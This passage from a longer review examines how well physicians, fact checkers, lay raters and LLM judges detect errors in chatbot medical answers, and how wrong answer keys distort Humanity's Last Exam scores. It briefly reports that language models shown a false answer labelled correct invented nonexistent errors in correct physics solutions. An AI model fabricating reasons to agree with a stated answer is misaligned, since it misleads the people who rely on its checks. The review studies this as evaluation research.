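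The 87% is probably an overestimate. An answer counted as low accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and one said "yes", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written them, which may have made them harsher. In a follow-up, Shekar and colleagues had three of the four physicians also rate the doctors' answers, and they scored the AI's answers as much less accurate than the doctors'. Six other physicians who didn't know the sources saw no significant difference. The two groups were different people, so knowing the source may not explain all of the gap, but the result is a reason for caution about the Hannover evaluators, who nearly always knew which answer came from ChatGPT.

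The study predates current models, and its participants, mostly aged 18 to 49, only imagined themselves as patients and saw single questions and answers. The ratings still show how preference data can go wrong. Laypeople found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', whether or not the AI was accurate. The doctors' replies on HealthTap were often terse and full of typing errors. If lay raters had compared the answers directly, they might well have chosen many inaccurate AI answers because they were clearer.

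### Bringing in experts from the start

In all these studies, the experts judged answers that someone else had collected or ordered. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, argue that this is too late to involve experts, because people from outside a field don't know which distinctions matter in it and so write the wrong questions and choose the wrong measures. An expert who reviews the results at the end can't repair that. They define a hallucination as a statement made without qualification that a competent expert finds incoherent, incorrect or unverified.

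Their evidence is a case study with 64 questions on US voting procedures and medical diagnosis. A political consultant with a doctorate in political science helped write the voting questions and supplied the answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions themselves from public sources, and a board-certified physician then answered them. Norman and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer all 64 and ran an automatic evaluator over both sets of answers. Its main score is

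hallucination score = factual claims per 100 words − (references to real-world evidence + signs that the text is fiction).

On voting, the consultant scored 9.2 and the model 11.0 (lower is better). In medicine, the formula gives about 14.9 for the physician and 3.2 for the model. The physician scored worse because he made many claims and cited nothing. Doctors don't cite sources when they talk to patients, and when asked what he would cite if he had to, he replied "med school". His score therefore doesn't mean that he hallucinated far more than GPT-3.5.

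Norman and colleagues conclude that involving experts late produces invalid metrics, but their case study supports only the narrower claim that nobody should trust a hallucination metric before checking how it scores good answers written by experts. The metric does not measure whether a claim is true, so it would have penalized the physician even if he had written every question himself. He might have objected to the metric if he had been present when the researchers chose it, but they did not test this. The voting questions involved an expert from the start, but they are also easier to score because the law fixes their answers. The study used one expert per field and only one model.

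The argument is stronger than the case study, and MedHalu supports it. A clinician involved in planning that benchmark could have checked the clean answers and selected errors that resemble real ones.

Experts are expensive, with consultants often charging several hundred dollars an hour. Norman and colleagues argue that this is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that many teams can reuse expert knowledge until the science or the law changes. Questions and reference answers can be reused this way, but judgments of free-text answers are harder to reuse because each new model writes new answers that somebody has to grade.

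### Separating knowledge from strictness

MedHalu gives the best evidence that expertise raises sensitivity, at least on the easier questions. It had 30 people in each group and labels that did not depend on the raters, and on HealthQA the experts caught more errors without raising more false alarms. It can't show whether a health degree helped through remembered facts, practice in looking things up or greater interest in the task.

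The cough study and the Hannover study lack such labels, so they can show that raters with different training flag different amounts, but not that the extra flags are correct. In the Hannover study, even the difference in amounts may be due to three individuals.

A crossed design could separate knowledge from strictness. Lung specialists and heart specialists would each judge answers from both fields. Other specialists would already have checked these answers, confirming errors in some and finding none in the rest. If each group caught more errors in its own field at the same rate of false alarms, specialist knowledge would be the likely reason. A group that flagged more answers in both fields would probably just be stricter. Some missed errors would still be oversights, which medically trained annotators also make on a first pass.

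## A medical hallucination benchmark checked a second time

Measuring how many errors annotators miss on a first pass requires searching the text they left unmarked. Cecil and Freedman did this for MDHJudgments, their dataset of chatbot answers to medical questions.

### From 541 answers to 834 disputed sections

The dataset contains 541 answers to questions that a patient or parent might ask about cystic fibrosis (an inherited disease of the lungs and digestion) or children's infections. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 32B wrote most of the answers, some with instructions to be brief or to give medical evidence. GPT-4.1 wrote 140 answers with a prompt designed to make it insert a factual error, so the share of wrong sections in the dataset is not an estimate of how often chatbots are wrong.

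The labeling had four steps:

1. First-pass annotators rated each answer as a whole, then judged it section by section, with a new section at every line break. They marked a section as wrong if it contained a false statement or gave the wrong impression of certainty, risk or urgency. Medical claims appeared in 2,161 sections, and 1,741 of these had more than one annotator.
2. GPT-5, as an LLM judge, read each of these sections and decided whether anything in it was wrong, with a short reason. Its prompt warned that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one.
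3. Cecil and Freedman picked 834 sections for review. Annotators had disagreed with one another on 402 of them, and only the judge had flagged another 389. In 35, the prompt should have produced an error but nobody had flagged one. In the last eight, annotators had found an error and the judge had not.
4. At least one medical expert and one fact checker adjudicated each section separately. The 21 medical experts were general practitioners whose professional certificates the recruitment platform Prolific had reviewed, and they answered from their own knowledge. The 156 fact checkers had passed Prolific's skills tests and had to look for a trustworthy source.

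The adjudicating doctors were not specialists, since Prolific did not select them for experience with cystic fibrosis or pediatric infections.

### What the second look found

The medical experts found errors in 692 of the 834 sections, and the fact checkers found errors in 596. Cecil and Freedman created two reference standards by adding each group's verdicts separately to the labels on which all first-pass annotators had agreed. They left out sections on which two adjudicators from the same group disagreed.

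| | Precision / recall, medical-expert reference | Precision / recall, fact-checker reference |
|---|---|---|
| Individual first-pass annotator | 87% / 21% | 75% / 20% |
| GPT-5, the run that supplied sections for review | 90% / 71% | 90% / 80% |
| GPT-5, new runs (median of nine) | 82% / 67% | 81% / 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, new runs (median of nine) | 83% / 59% | 81% / 65% |

First-pass annotators were usually right when they flagged something, but they approved 79% of wrong answers. Judging by how often pairs of annotators agreed, the average annotator flagged about 8% of sections, whereas about 32% (692 of 2,161) were wrong according to the medical experts. A benchmark with one annotator per answer would therefore have reported roughly a quarter of the experts' error rate.

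The judge found far more errors than any one annotator but missed 29% of those in the medical-expert reference. The missed errors were in the reference because an annotator had flagged them or the prompt had called for an error, so without the human first pass the reference would have lacked many of them.

The annotators' ratings of whole answers were an even rougher guide. The correlation between an answer's accuracy rating and its share of wrong sections was −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect match. Most answers with three or more sections and the highest possible rating contained at least one section with an error. Raters who supply preference data usually judge whole answers too, so they can easily reward an answer with errors they would have found by checking it piece by piece.

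### Why a good detector can look useless

If Cecil and Freedman had stopped after the first pass and kept only the sections on which all annotators agreed, they would have had 1,339 sections, with only six labeled as containing an error. GPT-5 found five of those six, a recall of 83%, but its precision was 2%, which implies that it flagged about 250 sections. Anyone testing error detectors on these labels would have rejected GPT-5 for raising too many false alarms. After adjudicators reviewed the disputed sections, its precision was 90%.

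The arithmetic is simple if the detector finds the errors in the reference about as easily as the errors missing from it:

apparent precision = true precision × share of real errors that the reference contains.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sections with 300 errors, annotators recorded only 60 of the errors. A detector flags 250 sections and is right about 225. It catches 45 of the 60 recorded errors, so its apparent precision is 45/250, or 18%, although its true precision is 90%. Its apparent recall is 45/60, or 75%, which happens to match its true recall (225/300). A second detector that flags only the 60 recorded errors would score 100% on both measures, so a developer relying on these scores would choose it over the first, even though it is worse because it misses 240 errors.

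Adjudication reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When the original GPT-5 run flagged a section that annotators had passed, an adjudicator reviewed it, and the flag was added to the reference if it was correct. When a new run flags a section that nobody adjudicated, the flag counts as a false alarm even if it is right. That probably explains some of the drop in precision from 90% in the original GPT-5 run to 82% in the new ones. TREC, a long-running series of search engine evaluations, uses a similar method in which assessors review what both people and systems have found. Its results also favor the systems whose findings were reviewed.

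### How far to trust the adjudicators

Before giving any verdict, the adjudicators read that some reviewers had noticed issues with the excerpt. The medical experts' first verdicts were "major error" in 35% of cases and "minor error" in 30%. They saw no error in 22% and said they could not judge without research in 12%.

Experts who had not reported an error then answered another question, beginning "Assuming the comments are correct", about the reviewers' comments. Their answers changed another 20% of all verdicts to errors, including nearly all those where the expert had wanted to do research. The wording gave experts who couldn't check a comment little reason to reject it.

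Sometimes GPT-5's comment was a useful reminder. One answer listed ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the large bowel, as a cause of greasy stools. The expert at first saw no error. After reading GPT-5's comment that the disease does not usually have this effect because it is confined to the large bowel, the expert changed the verdict to a major error and wrote "I was initially wrong".

Removing every error added at this stage would shorten the medical experts' list by about a quarter. Even if the annotators had caught none of the removed errors, their recall would rise only from 21% to about 28%. This calculation may understate the comments' influence, because the experts could also change their first verdicts after reading them. But the influence would have to be several times larger for the annotators' recall to be high.

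Low agreement between adjudicators is a more serious weakness. Two medical experts reviewed 114 of the sections. Both found an error in 90, neither did in two, and they disagreed on 22. Raw agreement was 81%, but alpha was only 0.05. Among the 24 sections that at least one expert considered correct, the other expert found an error in 22, so one expert's "no error" verdict was a poor guide to the other's. Pairs of fact checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, with an alpha of about 0.15. The adjudicators worked alone, without the discussions that some medical imaging studies use to settle such disagreements.

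Even matching verdicts could conceal a disagreement about the facts. One answer said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of standard calories. A fact checker found a hospital leaflet saying that many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more than others, and marked a major error. The medical expert also marked a major error, but wrote that many children do need two to three times the usual intake. (The section had other mistakes, such as calling a diabetes drink specific to cystic fibrosis.)

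In another case, the disputed claim was that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause lasting fatigue. The fact checker searched the websites of major clinics, found no mention of lasting fatigue and classed the claim as a fabrication. The medical expert considered it a possible complication. A search of patient information can easily miss rare complications, so the medical expert may well have been right.

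The two stages also defined errors differently. First-pass annotators could pass a section if it was accurate enough to share with the person asking, and their guidelines did not require them to verify references. Adjudicators could report inaccuracies "too minor to matter", which counted as errors and made up nearly half of the medical experts' error verdicts. In about a fifth of the sections where these experts confirmed an error, at least one comment was about a citation, and in about a fifth at least one was about missing information. Some of the errors that annotators "missed" were therefore things they had not been asked to look for. This doesn't explain the major errors, which made up more than half of the error verdicts, unless they were also mostly about citations or omissions.

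All of this could make the first-pass annotators look worse than they were. However, about 1,300 sections received no second review because the annotators and the judge agreed about them, and undetected errors there could make the annotators look better than they were. Estimating how many errors remain would require adjudicating a random sample of these sections, which would also show how often adjudicators find fault with undisputed text.

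### Two re-checks of MedExpert

Cecil and Freedman then tried the same approach on an existing benchmark, *MedExpert*. Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) built it by having clinicians write questions about young adult mental health and prenatal care and annotate chatbot answers for accuracy and completeness. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which reuses the dataset, reports 108 questions, each with answers from five models. Usually one clinician annotated each answer, in one pass.

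Cecil and Freedman gave medical experts 124 sections on which GPT-5 disagreed with the published labels.

| | Reviewed | Confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by GPT-5 | 65 | 51 (78%) |
| Flagged only in MedExpert | 59 | 32 (54%) |

Two of the newly confirmed errors were in one answer about amniocentesis, in which a doctor takes fluid from around the fetus through the mother's abdomen. The answer described the patient's feet as being in stirrups, which is wrong but harmless. It also described mild bleeding afterwards as normal, although vaginal bleeding is a reason to contact a clinician. The expert rated the first error minor and the second major.

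As Cecil and Freedman make clear, the adjudicators used a broader definition of error than MedExpert's. They counted any inaccuracy and did not follow MedExpert's guidelines, while MedExpert's annotators focused on errors that could cause clinical harm. By MedExpert's standard, leaving the stirrups unmarked may have been correct. The 78% also covers only sections that GPT-5 had objected to, so it measures how often those objections held up and does not directly measure what share of MedExpert's labels is wrong.

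Another re-check, by a group that includes several of MedExpert's creators, moved the labels in the opposite direction. In Huang, Dai and colleagues' *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), five clinicians licensed in the two specialties reviewed all 225 sentences that the dataset had marked as factually wrong. They kept only 86 as factual errors. Of the other 139, they removed the error label from 63, reclassified 39 as general comments and treated 37 as involving omissions. Many of the original annotators' objections may therefore have been reasonable even though they were not about false statements.

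These clinicians also saw other opinions before deciding. Six language models had compared the claims with medical literature, and the clinicians saw their votes and reasoning. The votes probably leaned towards "no error", since GPT-5.4 rated 78% of the claims in these sentences as supported in the strongest setup that Huang and colleagues tested. Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators, by contrast, read comments arguing that something was wrong. Each group of reviewers may have moved towards the opinion it was shown.

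The two results are compatible, because reviewing flagged sentences can only lower the error count and reviewing unflagged sections can only raise it. Neither re-check covered enough of both kinds of text to establish whether MedExpert's overall error rate is too high or too low.

That leaves some doubt about results for detectors tested on the dataset. Huang and colleagues' GPT-5.4 setup had a precision of about 6% on the full set, where 224 of 10,174 sentences were labeled as errors. Precision could be that low even if no labels were missing, because labeled errors are so rare that wrongly flagging 6 or 7% of the correct sentences is enough to cause it. But the clinicians did not review the sentences that only the detector had flagged, so some of those false alarms may be real errors.

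### Recall by professional background

Among the first-pass annotators, the medical professionals did worst, which suggests that lack of medical knowledge does not explain the low recall in MDHJudgments.

| First-pass group | Annotators | Had to find a source | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 6 | Yes | 37% | 90% |
| Students training for medical professions | 6 | Yes | 22% | 89% |
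| Medical professionals | 8 | No | 12% | 80% |

These figures use the medical-expert reference. With the fact checkers' verdicts instead, recall was 35%, 23% and 11%.

The first pass does not show that medical training makes people worse at finding errors. Cecil and Freedman did not design it to compare groups, and each group labeled a different, non-random selection of sections. The AI researchers and students had to find at least one relevant web page for each answer, whereas the medical professionals could rely on memory. The professionals may also have let more simplifications pass because they considered them harmless. In MedHalu, people with health degrees caught more errors than laypeople did when both groups judged the same answers and could look things up.

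A comparison with the adjudicators suggests that the task mattered more than the annotators' credentials. The first-pass medical professionals flagged about one in eight of the errors in the reference, while the adjudicating medical experts reported errors in 65% of the disputed sections in answer to the first question. The adjudicators saw short excerpts and knew that someone had found a problem. The first-pass annotators read whole answers, averaging eight sections, and expected most of them to be fine. The comparison is partly circular because the adjudicators' verdicts define the reference. Still, medical knowledge does not easily explain the gap, since both groups had professional training.

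Scientists miss errors even in answers about their own papers, where they should have all the knowledge they need. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists and engineers through NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers and posed 12 questions about them. A system built on Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model, retrieved passages from the papers and wrote the answers. The scientists first commented freely while reading, then reviewed the answers again with a checklist of possible errors.

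All ten scientists noticed unprompted where the system had misinterpreted a paper, and the checklist added nothing there. But only one set out to check whether the references in the answers were correct. One scientist mentioned fabricated citation details, such as wrong authors or journals, during the free reading, and eight did when they used the checklist. One scientist spotted an error only because it was in their own name.

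Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know that language models often invent citations, and that checking references is tedious when time is limited. Someone who knows a paper well can easily notice a misreading of its argument, but has to look up the reference to catch a wrong page number or journal. A benchmark that relied on these scientists' unprompted comments would have recorded the misreadings and missed most of the fabricated references.

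The checklist had 34 questions, and the scientists found it tiring. Since everyone used it on a second reading, some of the improvement may have come from rereading alone. A comparison group that reread the answers without the checklist would have shown how much of the improvement did.

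## Humanity's Last Exam and its wrong answer keys

Many benchmarks avoid judging free text by asking questions that have one short correct answer. An expert writes an answer key in advance, and a program or an LLM judge compares each model's answers with it. Mistakes in the key usually raise the measured error rate because correct answers are marked wrong, whereas raters who overlook errors lower it.

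### Experts who had to solve the questions

Rein and colleagues (2023) tested the answer key of their benchmark *GPQA* by having other people answer its questions. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in biology, physics or chemistry wrote 448 difficult multiple-choice questions. Other experts in the same field then tried to answer them, as did skilled non-experts, who could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. The non-experts got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The experts got 65% right, or 74% discounting clear mistakes they later recognized.

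When a second expert independently reaches the key's answer, the key is probably right. A disagreement is harder to interpret, because either the expert or the key may be wrong. Judging by the non-experts' scores, people from outside the field could probably have checked very little of the key, even with web access.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is larger and harder, with 2,500 questions from over a hundred subjects, but its creators did not ask a second expert to solve each question before accepting it. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe the process:

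1. A contributor submitted a question with its answer and a rationale explaining the solution. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, tried to answer it. The question went forward only if every model failed. For multiple-choice questions, one model could succeed, since it might have guessed.
2. One to three reviewers with a graduate degree in the field gave feedback on the question.
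3. Organizers and reviewers chose the final questions from those with good reviews.

Nearly 1,000 people contributed to Humanity's Last Exam. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

According to the preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers did not have to verify a rationale in full if doing so would take more than five minutes. The version later published in *Nature* drops the time limit, but reviewers were still not expected to check every solution completely. Few solutions to graduate-level problems can be checked in five minutes, so reviewers probably accepted most answers on the contributor's word.

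### A filter that lets wrong keys through

Requiring models to fail makes an exam harder, but it also raises the share of wrong keys. If the key is right, a question passes only when the models get it wrong. If the key is wrong, the question passes when the models get it right, and also when they make any mistake other than the one in the key. Assuming that models never make the same mistake as the key,

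share of wrong keys after the filter = w / (w + (1 − w) × f),

where w is the share of wrong keys among all submissions and f is the share of correctly keyed questions that the models fail.

HLE's creators logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed the filter. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key, all 2,100 would pass and make up 16% of the 13,000. The 3% is invented, and many attempts were presumably new versions of an earlier question, but that probably makes the problem worse. Contributors had to keep revising a question with a correct key until the models failed, whereas a wrong key made the models appear to fail at once and gave the contributor no reason to look again.

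A later clean-up had the same weakness. The creators looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, then removed those whose answers were easy to find. But if the web contradicts the answer key, a model that finds the right answer is marked wrong, so this check would never pick out the question.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, thinks the incentive to defeat models also produced trick questions that confused their own writers. One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the listed answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, that it is probably a solid, and that published inventories of Earth's noble gases don't include it.

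### Why the audits disagree

FutureHouse estimated that 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that peer-reviewed papers directly contradict. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

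Humanity's Last Exam reports lower figures. The organizers recruited students from top US universities to solve two samples of 200 questions from the whole public set. The students, the organizers and the question's author then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After the first round, the organizers removed or revised questions with similar faults, and the second round gave a final error rate of 15.4%. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

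In response to FutureHouse, the creators had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They found a disagreement rate of about 18%, which rises to 25% if the same reviews are judged by a stricter rule that counts a question as faulty when even one expert dissents. That is just below FutureHouse's range, so most of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may be due to how each group counted disagreements.

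The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI defend the more lenient rule. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the key. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments and have no published answer. The creators also point out that physicians often disagree on complex health topics. These are good reasons not to call every disputed key wrong. But HLE's answers are supposed to be unambiguous and easy to verify. A question that trained reviewers can't settle without its author's help doesn't meet that standard, even if the author is right.

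The definition matters in physics too. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) selected 99 text-only physics questions with exact answers that took several steps of reasoning to reach. In 16 of them, the key was incorrect or physically impossible. Their main study used 90 of the 99. They corrected the key for 14 of these and dropped another 11, mostly because the questions were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The key used 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. In total, 25 of the 90 questions (28%) were unusable as written.

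### HLE-Verified

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its rationale separately, and several AI models made eight attempts at each question. Internal experts then decided whether to accept the question unchanged. If a question was faulty but seemed repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, models suggested others, and internal experts chose the final version. Most of the experts had a master's degree or a doctorate.

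Zhai and colleagues confirmed 668 questions, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up nearly three quarters of the total, but not all of them had wrong keys. Many revisions only fixed the rationale, which has no effect on scores, and others corrected notation. Confirmation required positive evidence that a question was sound, so some uncertain questions may be fine. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle the answer, so the uncertain group partly reflects the limits of their reviewers' knowledge.

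Some errors were plain. One key gave the reticular formation as the site of damage that completely paralyzes the nerve controlling most eye movements, and the experts changed this to the midbrain. Another correction depends on how one reads the question, which was about a technique in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each word. The task was to say how often the second accepts the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because different calculations on the same chip can give slightly different results. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is true in theory, although the contributor may have been describing what happens on real hardware.

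The revisions had a large effect on scores. These results are for text-only questions, and "changed" means that the revision altered the question or the answer.

| | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
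| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarize the gains as 7–10 points overall and 30–40 points on the changed questions. Dividing one gain by the other gives the share of questions that changed. For GPT-5.2 it is 9.95/38.04, or 26%, and most other models give a similar figure. That makes it possible to line up the audits:

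| Audit | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE's creators | Sample of all subjects | Fault agreed after discussion | 15.4% |
| HLE's creators | Biology, chemistry, health | Fault upheld by several reviewers | 18% |
| HLE's creators | Biology, chemistry, health | One expert dissents | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published evidence contradicts the key | 29% |
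| Yeadon and colleagues | Multi-step physics | Key incorrect or unphysical | 16% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All text-only questions | Question or answer changed | About 26% |

A reasonable estimate is that roughly one in six answer keys is wrong, and that about a quarter of the questions are faulty if ambiguous wording and disputed answers also count.

The results also fit the idea that the filter let wrong keys through. The seven models Zhai and colleagues report on all scored between 43% and 52% on the revised questions. Their calculated scores on the remaining questions range from about 24% (Grok 4.1) to 48% (Gemini 3 Pro). Weaker models did much better on the revised questions than on the others, which would be expected if many of the revised questions were ordinary ones that had entered the exam only because their keys were wrong. But the same pattern could appear if the revisions favored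 the answers that models tend to give.

### What a wrong key does to a score

If a share w of the keys is wrong, a model's score is

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − w) + w × m,

where true accuracy refers to the correctly keyed questions and m is the share of wrong keys that the model happens to match. With 18% wrong keys and no matches, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 0.80 × 0.82 = 65.6%, or about 66%. A perfect model scores 82%.

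In the terms used for raters, such a key has perfect sensitivity but a specificity of only 82%, so most of a very accurate model's recorded errors are false alarms. If the model is right 95% of the time, its measured error rate is 22.1%, and 17.1 of those percentage points are correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the key.

If no model ever matches a wrong key, the ranking stays the same, but a 10-point lead in true accuracy shrinks to 8.2 points. In HLE-Verified, the order of the models hardly changed after the revision, though Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 narrowed from 7.1 to 4.9 points. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), however, cites an audit of a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, in which correcting the questions and reference answers could change the ranking of the methods.

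Models match some wrong keys, either because they make the same mistake as the contributor or because they learned the key in training. HLE's questions and answers are public, so models become more likely to have learned the keys over time. A model that scored 90% on an exam with 18% wrong keys would have to match some of them, and part of its lead over a model at 82% would come from wrong answers.

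Wrong keys also make models look overconfident. HLE's calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence in its answers and the share of them that match the key. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the revision, so much of its apparent overconfidence on those questions came from errors in the exam.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

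Wrong answer keys occur even when nobody chooses questions to defeat models. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) compiled 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems by asking leading specialists for difficult problems with easily checked answers. They did not reject a problem for being solvable by a model. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighboring specialty much longer.

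OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems. The organizers took these back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many keys they corrected, but with 50 problems, each wrong key would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points.

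They also found two problems whose wording allowed more than one convention, and changed the grading to accept the conventions that models had used. The one problem Astra failed, which no other model solved either, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues say its solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt".

The specialists could correct themselves because checking a finished calculation is easier than producing one. Once they knew another solver had reached a different number, they could go back through the steps and look for the mistake. Disagreement with a strong model is therefore a good reason to recheck an answer key, even if no available reviewer could have solved the problem alone. A specialist might simply defer to the model, but in physics other people can usually confirm an error in a derivation.

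Like adjudication, though, this check covered only disagreements. Two independent solvers are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance, but some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems. If Astra repeated a tool's error, its answer would match the wrong key and the check would miss it.

A reviewer who knows less than the model can sometimes test an answer without following the whole argument. One HLE mathematics key gave a general formula for a quantity that depends on a whole number n. The HLE-Verified experts calculated the first few cases directly and found that the formula gave the wrong values. Simulations and numerical checks can test answers to many physics problems in the same way. They help little with a question about what a contributor once saw in the laboratory, because only repeating the experiment or finding a published record could show that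 the key is right.

### Models as auditors

Auditors can use models' answers to decide which keys an expert should check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question in its exams that no model or only one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam and none in a college exam or a doctoral exam. This method takes little expert time, and people made the final decision. But it would have missed any wrong key that two or more models matched, and the corrections could hardly have lowered the models' scores overall.

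Models can share a mistake with an answer key if both rely on the same source. One HLE question asked how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The key's answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded from the US pharmacy standard that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that staff should use an ampule immediately. AI research tools often give the one-hour answer too, apparently because of a misleading slide on the website of California's pharmacy board, so an audit that relied on agreement between models would have confirmed the key.

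An AI auditor that sees the answer key alongside a solution may also invent reasons to support the key. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven language models correct physics solutions together with a false answer described as known to be correct. The models flagged errors in these solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they saw the true answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they claimed the error was in the middle of the reasoning, where there was none. It is safer to have the model solve the question first and then compare its answer with the key.

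HLE-Verified used both approaches. In the first stage, models solved each question without seeing the key. In the second, a model that proposed repairs saw the original answer, the rationale and earlier responses from other models. Zhai and colleagues used agreement between models as evidence and left final decisions to experts, but those experts could see what the models suggested. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points from the revision, no more than most of its competitors, so there is no sign that the changes favored it. It is harder to tell whether they favored language models in general. Experts could test this by solving a random sample of the revised questions without seeing the old key or any model's answer.

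## Dietitians, psychologists and lay users choosing between answers

Good dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease can take many forms, so raters can't use an answer key to decide which of two answers is better. They have to judge for themselves, and they may choose without noticing any errors or pick the better answer for the wrong reason.

### Two kinds of rater and one LLM judge

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared how experts, lay users and an LLM judge choose between answers. The researchers prepared 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians (with 9.6 years' experience on average) and ten clinical psychologists (15.2 years) chose the better answer overall in their own field. They also compared the answers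 on narrower points, such as accuracy and clarity, and explained their choices. Ten lay users per field, recruited on Prolific, also chose the better answer overall. The judge was GPT-4, which the researchers ran once with plain instructions and once with instructions to act as an expert in the field.

| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
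| Experts with the plain judge | 64% | 60% |
| Lay users with the plain judge | 80% | 80% |
| Experts with the judge acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay users with the judge acting as an expert | 76% | 76% |

Choosing at random would give 50%. The experts' 68% and 64% in the paper's abstract were measured with the judge acting as an expert, so the comparable figure for lay users is 76%, not 80%.

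Every figure for agreement with the judge is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that each is based on 25 questions with one verdict per group. If so, lay users agreed with the plain judge on only four more dietetics questions than experts did, and five more mental health questions. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference (p < 0.0001), which would be consistent with counting all ten raters' votes on a question as separate observations. Counted by question, lay users agreed with the plain judge on 40 of 50 and experts on 31 of 50, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

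Agreement with the judge also compares people only indirectly. On the same assumption, lay users and dietitians could have agreed with each other on between 44% and 84% of the questions.

Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the judge is closer to lay users because developers trained models like GPT-4 mostly on lay preferences. They did not test this, and GPT-4 and the lay users may instead both have chosen more detailed answers. Telling the judge to act as an expert moved each figure by 4 points, or one question, so it was no substitute for asking experts.

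### What each group looks for

The experts often rejected answers as harmful or outdated. One dietitian wanted a warning about the dangers of the ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and praised answers for being detailed or following the instructions.

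Some of the disagreement was about presentation. Experts tended to prefer short, simple answers, while GPT-4 judged more detailed answers to be clearer. One psychologist liked a brief list of symptoms because a longer one might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. When asked which answer was more accurate, the plain judge agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time and with the dietitians 56%, but each figure is based on only about ten questions.

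For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked people to write down their criteria for a good answer. They interviewed five dietitians and five lay people who had received nutrition advice, as well as five math teachers and five lay people who had received help with their studies. Each person wrote criteria for three prompts, first without seeing any answers and then after reading three from language models. These are the average numbers of nutrition criteria per person on some of the topics.

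| | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
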